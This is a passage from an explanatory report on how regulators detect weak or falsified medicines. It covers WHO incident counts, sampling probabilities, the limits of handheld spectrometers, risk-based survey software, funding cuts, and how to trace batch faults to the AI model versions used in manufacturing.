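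Pooling records from many clinics could reveal a weak batch that a single clinic cannot detect. Across all 100 clinics, the weak antibiotic leads to 200 treatment failures instead of the expected 150, and chance would typically move that total by only about 11. Software could easily detect such a jump if the clinics recorded which batch each child received. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a resolution that encourages countries to use digital tools to monitor the safety of medicines and mentions AI's potential for this work, according to WHO's *79th World Health Assembly adopts resolution to strengthen pharmacovigilance* (2026). For finding weak batches, though, recording batch numbers would probably help more than a better algorithm.

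### What WHO's incident count measures

National regulators report bad medicines to WHO's Global Surveillance and Monitoring System through designated staff called focal points. The system recorded 877 incidents between August 2017 and December 2021, and the number rose by an average of 36.3 per cent a year, according to WHO's *Global surveillance and monitoring system for substandard and falsified medical products* (2024).

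That is about 200 incidents a year worldwide. Indian authorities listed 211 substandard products for October 2025 alone. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and one incident can involve several batches, but they suggest that WHO hears about only a small part of what national laboratories find. Those laboratories test only a small part of what is on sale.

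In November 2023 WHO staff told member states that recorded incidents had risen by nearly 60 per cent in two years. Health Policy Watch reports that the number doubled between 2019 and 2023, which works out at about 19 per cent a year. If these figures all count incidents in the same way, growth has slowed since the system's early years, when a small starting number made percentage increases look large.

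Reports of bad medicines can rise because detection and reporting improve, even if the medicines stay the same. WHO staff attributed part of the increase to better market surveillance, and in 2024 they noted that training events affected how much countries reported. By May 2025, 45 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region had focal points in the system, up from five, according to Health Policy Watch. WHO also uses software that searches news articles for incidents.

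Suppose 10,000 bad batches go on sale every year and countries report 1 per cent of them, so WHO records 100 incidents. If training raises the share reported to 2 per cent, the count doubles, although patients are no worse off. If a budget cut leaves regulators unable to afford sampling, they could report fewer incidents, and the decline could be mistaken for an improvement.

The records are also uneven. At a 2022 meeting, member states noted that reporting differed among WHO's regions and that countries classified products differently, according to the Fight the Fakes Alliance. Manufacturers were the main source of about 70 per cent of incidents involving diagnostic tests. The member states' plan for 2024–2025 still called for agreement on whether the system exists to manage individual incidents or to generate knowledge. The system is useful for spreading warnings, but prevalence surveys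 give a better idea of how common bad medicines are.

### Thirty samples from the market

A survey does not need a suspicious doctor, but it can easily miss a single bad batch. If the batch makes up 2 per cent of the stock and inspectors draw 30 random samples, the chance that at least one comes from it is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45 per cent.

If the inspectors use a screening device that detects 60 per cent of bad samples, each sample has a 1.2 per cent chance of revealing the bad batch (0.02 × 0.60), and the overall chance over 30 samples falls to 30 per cent (1 − 0.988³⁰). The table shows how this chance changes with more samples.

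| Samples | Bad samples that the test recognises | Chance of finding the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 45% |
| 30 | 60% | 30% |
| 149 | 100% | 95% |
| 249 | 60% | 95% |
| 300 | 60% | 97% |

The last row shows the main argument for cheap devices. If a device costs a tenth as much per sample as a laboratory test, inspectors can screen 300 samples for the price of 30 laboratory tests, and they are twice as likely to find the batch even though the device misses many bad samples. The device will also flag some good samples. If it flags 5 per cent of them, inspectors will send about 15 good samples and three or four bad ones to the laboratory, still far fewer than 300. WHO's draft recommends a tiered approach like this, in which inspectors look at the product and its packaging, screen it with a device, and reserve laboratory tests for the samples that need them. It also recommends that national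 law let regulators act on a screening result, for example by holding a suspect product until the laboratory has finished.

But the calculation assumes that the device has an independent chance of detecting the fault in each sample. Tablets from one batch often share the same fault, and a device that cannot detect a dose that is 90 per cent of the stated amount will still miss it after 300 tablets.

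### What a handheld device can detect

Handheld spectrometers are good at checking whether the right drug is present. A Raman device compares the light pattern from a tablet with a library of known substances, then displays "pass" or "fail". The inspector often doesn't have to open the packet. The method works well on falsified tablets that contain chalk or the wrong drug, because their pattern is quite different from the genuine drug's.

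A tablet with too little drug produces the same pattern as a full-strength one, only slightly weaker, and the pattern's strength also varies with the tablet's position, its coating and how tightly the factory pressed it. WHO's draft, whose comparison relies mainly on three recent reviews, concludes that most screening technologies pass samples with 80 per cent of the declared amount of drug, and that even samples with 50 per cent often pass.

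| Method | Absent or wrong drug | Weak dose | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Cannot confirm the drug | Cannot measure it | Genuine packaging gives no warning |
| Handheld Raman | Good | Rarely built into field devices | Coatings and fluorescence can hide the drug |
| Near-infrared, reflected light | Good with a library of finished products | Possible after calibration for each product | Libraries are often lacking |
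| Thin-layer chromatography | Good | Detects only large errors | Destroys the sample and needs a reference standard |
| Paper test card | Good for about 20 drugs | Very imprecise | Confuses some similar drugs |
| Liquid chromatography in a laboratory | Very good | Very good | Slow, costly and needs trained staff |

These devices are therefore weakest on the most common fault. According to WHO, most of the substandard products that surveys detect still contain more than 80 per cent of the declared drug. In the 2022 prevalence review described earlier, only 13.8 per cent of failed samples contained less than half. A device that recognised all of those samples and no others would find about 14 per cent of the bad batches that inspectors sampled. If inspectors took 30 samples and a typical bad batch made up 2 per cent of stock, the chance of finding it would be about 6 per cent (0.138 × 0.45),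 rather than 30 per cent.

Low-dose medicines are also difficult to check because reflection spectrometers typically need the drug to make up at least 1 to 2 per cent of the tablet's weight. Warfarin, at 2.5 per cent in the earlier example, would be only just above that limit, so a device might confirm that it was present but would be very unlikely to measure a shortfall of 8 per cent. No commercial field device tests dissolution, so tablets that contain the right dose but release it too slowly will also pass.

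Weighing the tablets needs only a good balance, and WHO's draft describes it as a reliable indicator of manufacturing faults. It would catch a press that makes light tablets but not the biased sensor, because a tablet with too little drug and slightly more filler weighs the same.

AI can help interpret the signals, but the evidence for weak doses is not encouraging. A phone app can read the colours on a paper test card, for example, but its dose estimate remains very imprecise. A neural network might estimate the dose better from a near-infrared spectrum if it were trained on enough samples of that product. The Bamako researchers collected 58 batches to study one strength of paracetamol. A regulator may have to check hundreds of products, each with its own fillers, and would need to repeat much of this work whenever a manufacturer changed its recipe. For this reason, WHO's draft describes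 such calibration as better suited to manufacturers than to regulators. The draft compares types of instrument rather than individual AI models, so a particular AI product could do better, but the buyer should ask for results on tablets with 80 or 90 per cent of the stated dose.

The inspector's device could also repeat the factory's mistake. If a regulator built its reference library from tablets made on the biased production line, the device would treat 92 per cent of the dose as normal. WHO's draft avoids most of this problem by defining a reference sample as one that has passed full laboratory testing.

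Many regulators lack the knowledge to judge these claims. WHO's *Report of existing technologies used to screen and detect substandard and falsified* (2025), by a working group of member states, surveys the methods that countries use. The obstacle countries named most often was a lack of technical knowledge. WHO wrote its draft guidance in response, and planned to put it before an expert committee for possible adoption in October 2026.

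### Choosing where to look

A bad batch may be concentrated in one part of a country. Suppose a batch makes up 20 per cent of the stock in one of ten equal districts and none elsewhere, so it is still 2 per cent of the national stock. Taking three samples from each district gives a 49 per cent chance of including the batch (1 − 0.8³). If inspectors take all 30 samples in one district picked at random, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, because nine of the ten districts don't have the batch.

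A regulator can improve on both plans by using information about risk. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of guessing the right district, and takes 12 samples there and two in each of the other nine. The chance of including the batch is 93 per cent if the guess is right and 36 per cent if it is wrong, for an average of 65 per cent. Taking all 30 samples in the suspected district would give only a 50 per cent chance, so it helps to take some in districts that seem safe.

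WHO's Epione is software for planning and running such surveys. It automates data collection and is meant to help regulators choose samples by risk. WHO expected to offer it to countries in the first half of 2024, and its member states set a target of at least ten countries using it by the end of 2025. There seems to be no public figure for how many countries use it, and no published test of whether it finds more bad medicines than a simpler plan. The cancer-control union was still urging governments to support tools like Epione in February 2026.

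An older tool, MedRS, does similar work. USP, which publishes the US pharmacopoeia, describes it as a free web platform that weighs risks by medicine, location and type of outlet, then calculates how many samples a survey needs. Neither tool tests a medicine, so the results still depend on the laboratory or device that the regulator uses.

A survey's purpose also limits what it can find. WHO (2016) sensibly advises planners to choose the medicines, sampling sites and tests to fit the survey's objectives, but a survey designed to find weak antibiotics will not reveal a nitrosamine in a blood-pressure drug. If a factory switched from laboratory tests to a prediction model, officials would take extra samples only if they knew about the switch and treated it as a risk.

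### Reform and shrinking budgets

WHO's member states coordinate their work on bad medicines through a forum called the Member State mechanism, set up in 2012. It develops guidance, training and shared plans, but has no legal power to punish suppliers. After an independent evaluation, countries had to decide whether to keep it. The activist network People's Health Movement supported replacing it with a new format that would report to WHO's director-general (PHM, 2025). The network argued that a separate body was unnecessary, especially with so little money available, and that stronger national regulators mattered more.

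In May 2025 the World Health Assembly postponed the decision. The mechanism later proposed another option that kept it in place, and in February 2026 WHO's Executive Board supported replacing its scattered activities with three workstreams, according to the World Patients Alliance. The 2024–2025 plan had listed ten activities, and some of the working groups had struggled to get members to attend. In May 2026 an Assembly committee noted the reports before it, according to PHM (2026). Fewer workstreams may mean fewer meetings, but the reform does not itself pay for any samples or laboratory tests.

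Even before the aid cuts of 2025, WHO staff described the financial sustainability of the mechanism's work as a concern at both the 2023 and 2024 meetings. Nigeria told the Assembly in May 2026 that development aid had fallen by about 23 per cent in 2025, the largest annual decline on record. WHO's base budget for 2026–2027 was not fully financed in February 2026. Donors also earmark much of their money, so WHO cannot easily move it to a programme that runs short.

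Donors have paid for many medicine surveys in poorer countries, so these cuts put the surveys at risk. *Improving Public Safety Using Risk-Based*, published by a medicine-quality programme (PQM) funded by the American aid agency USAID, lists moving monitoring from donor support to local funding as a goal. The US government dismantled USAID in 2025, leaving less time for countries that had not yet made that move. In May 2025 WHO officials acknowledged that cuts were making it harder to fund both the mechanism and national surveillance.

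No public source seems to give the total loss to medicine-quality programmes or the number of surveys cancelled. If a programme cut its samples by 23 per cent, from 30 to 23, its chance of including the 2 per cent batch would fall from 45 to 37 per cent. If the programme closed, the chance would be zero, and the batch would go undetected until patients fell ill.

### Tracing a fault to a model version

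Even when surveillance finds a bad batch, the report is unlikely to show whether AI contributed. WHO's alert on Coldrif, for example, identifies the products, batches and manufacturers. No incident or recall form from WHO or a major regulator appears to include a question about whether a model helped to make, test or release the medicine. A weak tablet would be recorded as "low drug content" whether the cause was a biased sensor or a badly adjusted feeder. The FDA knew about the AI at Purolea because the owner told its inspectors. The lack of recorded AI-related incidents is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

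A better reporting form would record which decisions about the batch relied on a model, along with the model's name and version. The regulator could get these details from the manufacturer during the investigation, because the doctor or pharmacist who reports the problem would not know them. Adding a box labelled "AI used" would not help much, since it would not distinguish software that schedules maintenance from a sensor that replaces a laboratory test.

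Suppose a survey finds tablets with 92 per cent of the labelled dose, while the factory's sensor recorded 100 per cent. The tablets may have deteriorated in a hot shop. An investigator can check by testing samples from the same batch that the factory kept under proper storage. If those also contain 92 per cent, the fault probably arose in the factory.

The investigator then tries to reconstruct the reading. This is possible only if the factory stored the original spectra, not just the predicted values, with the time of each reading, the identity of the probe, and a copy of the model version then in use, including its settings. If the investigator runs the spectra through that version and again gets 100 per cent, the record is probably genuine and the model misread the tablets. A different result would suggest that somebody altered the record or that the factory archived the wrong version.

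The investigator can look for the cause by running the same spectra through the previous software version. If that version gives 92 per cent, the software update introduced the error. If it also gives 100 per cent, the cause may be something that affects both versions, such as damp powder, a new filler or a wrong laboratory value in the calibration data. The factory's change log can help narrow this down, but if, for example, staff installed the update and switched filler suppliers in the same week, the investigator may have to make test blends with the old and new fillers to separate the effects.

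At one megabyte per photograph, photographing each tablet once in a batch of a million produces a terabyte of images. A factory might save space by keeping only the photographs of rejected tablets, but investigators would then lack the images they need when a defective tablet passes inspection.

Language models are harder to investigate. If an LLM omitted the diethylene glycol (DEG) test from a syrup's specification, it may include the test when asked again, because its answers vary. The investigator needs the original request, the documents the model received, its unedited draft and the reviewer's changes. Without the draft, the investigator can't tell whether the model left out the test or a person deleted it. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model before the investigation begins. EU rules require factories to keep batch records for at least five years after certification, and many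 hosted models are not available for that long.

If the fault lies in a supplier's product, the investigator also has to find the other factories that use the same version. The supplier may be the only one with a list of them, and may be in a country where the regulator has no authority. Suppose regulators in Ghana and India each report one batch of weak tablets, from different manufacturers and with different ingredients. The incidents would look unrelated in WHO's system. But if both reports named the same version of the same calibration software, somebody could see the connection and warn the other factories before their next batches went on sale.
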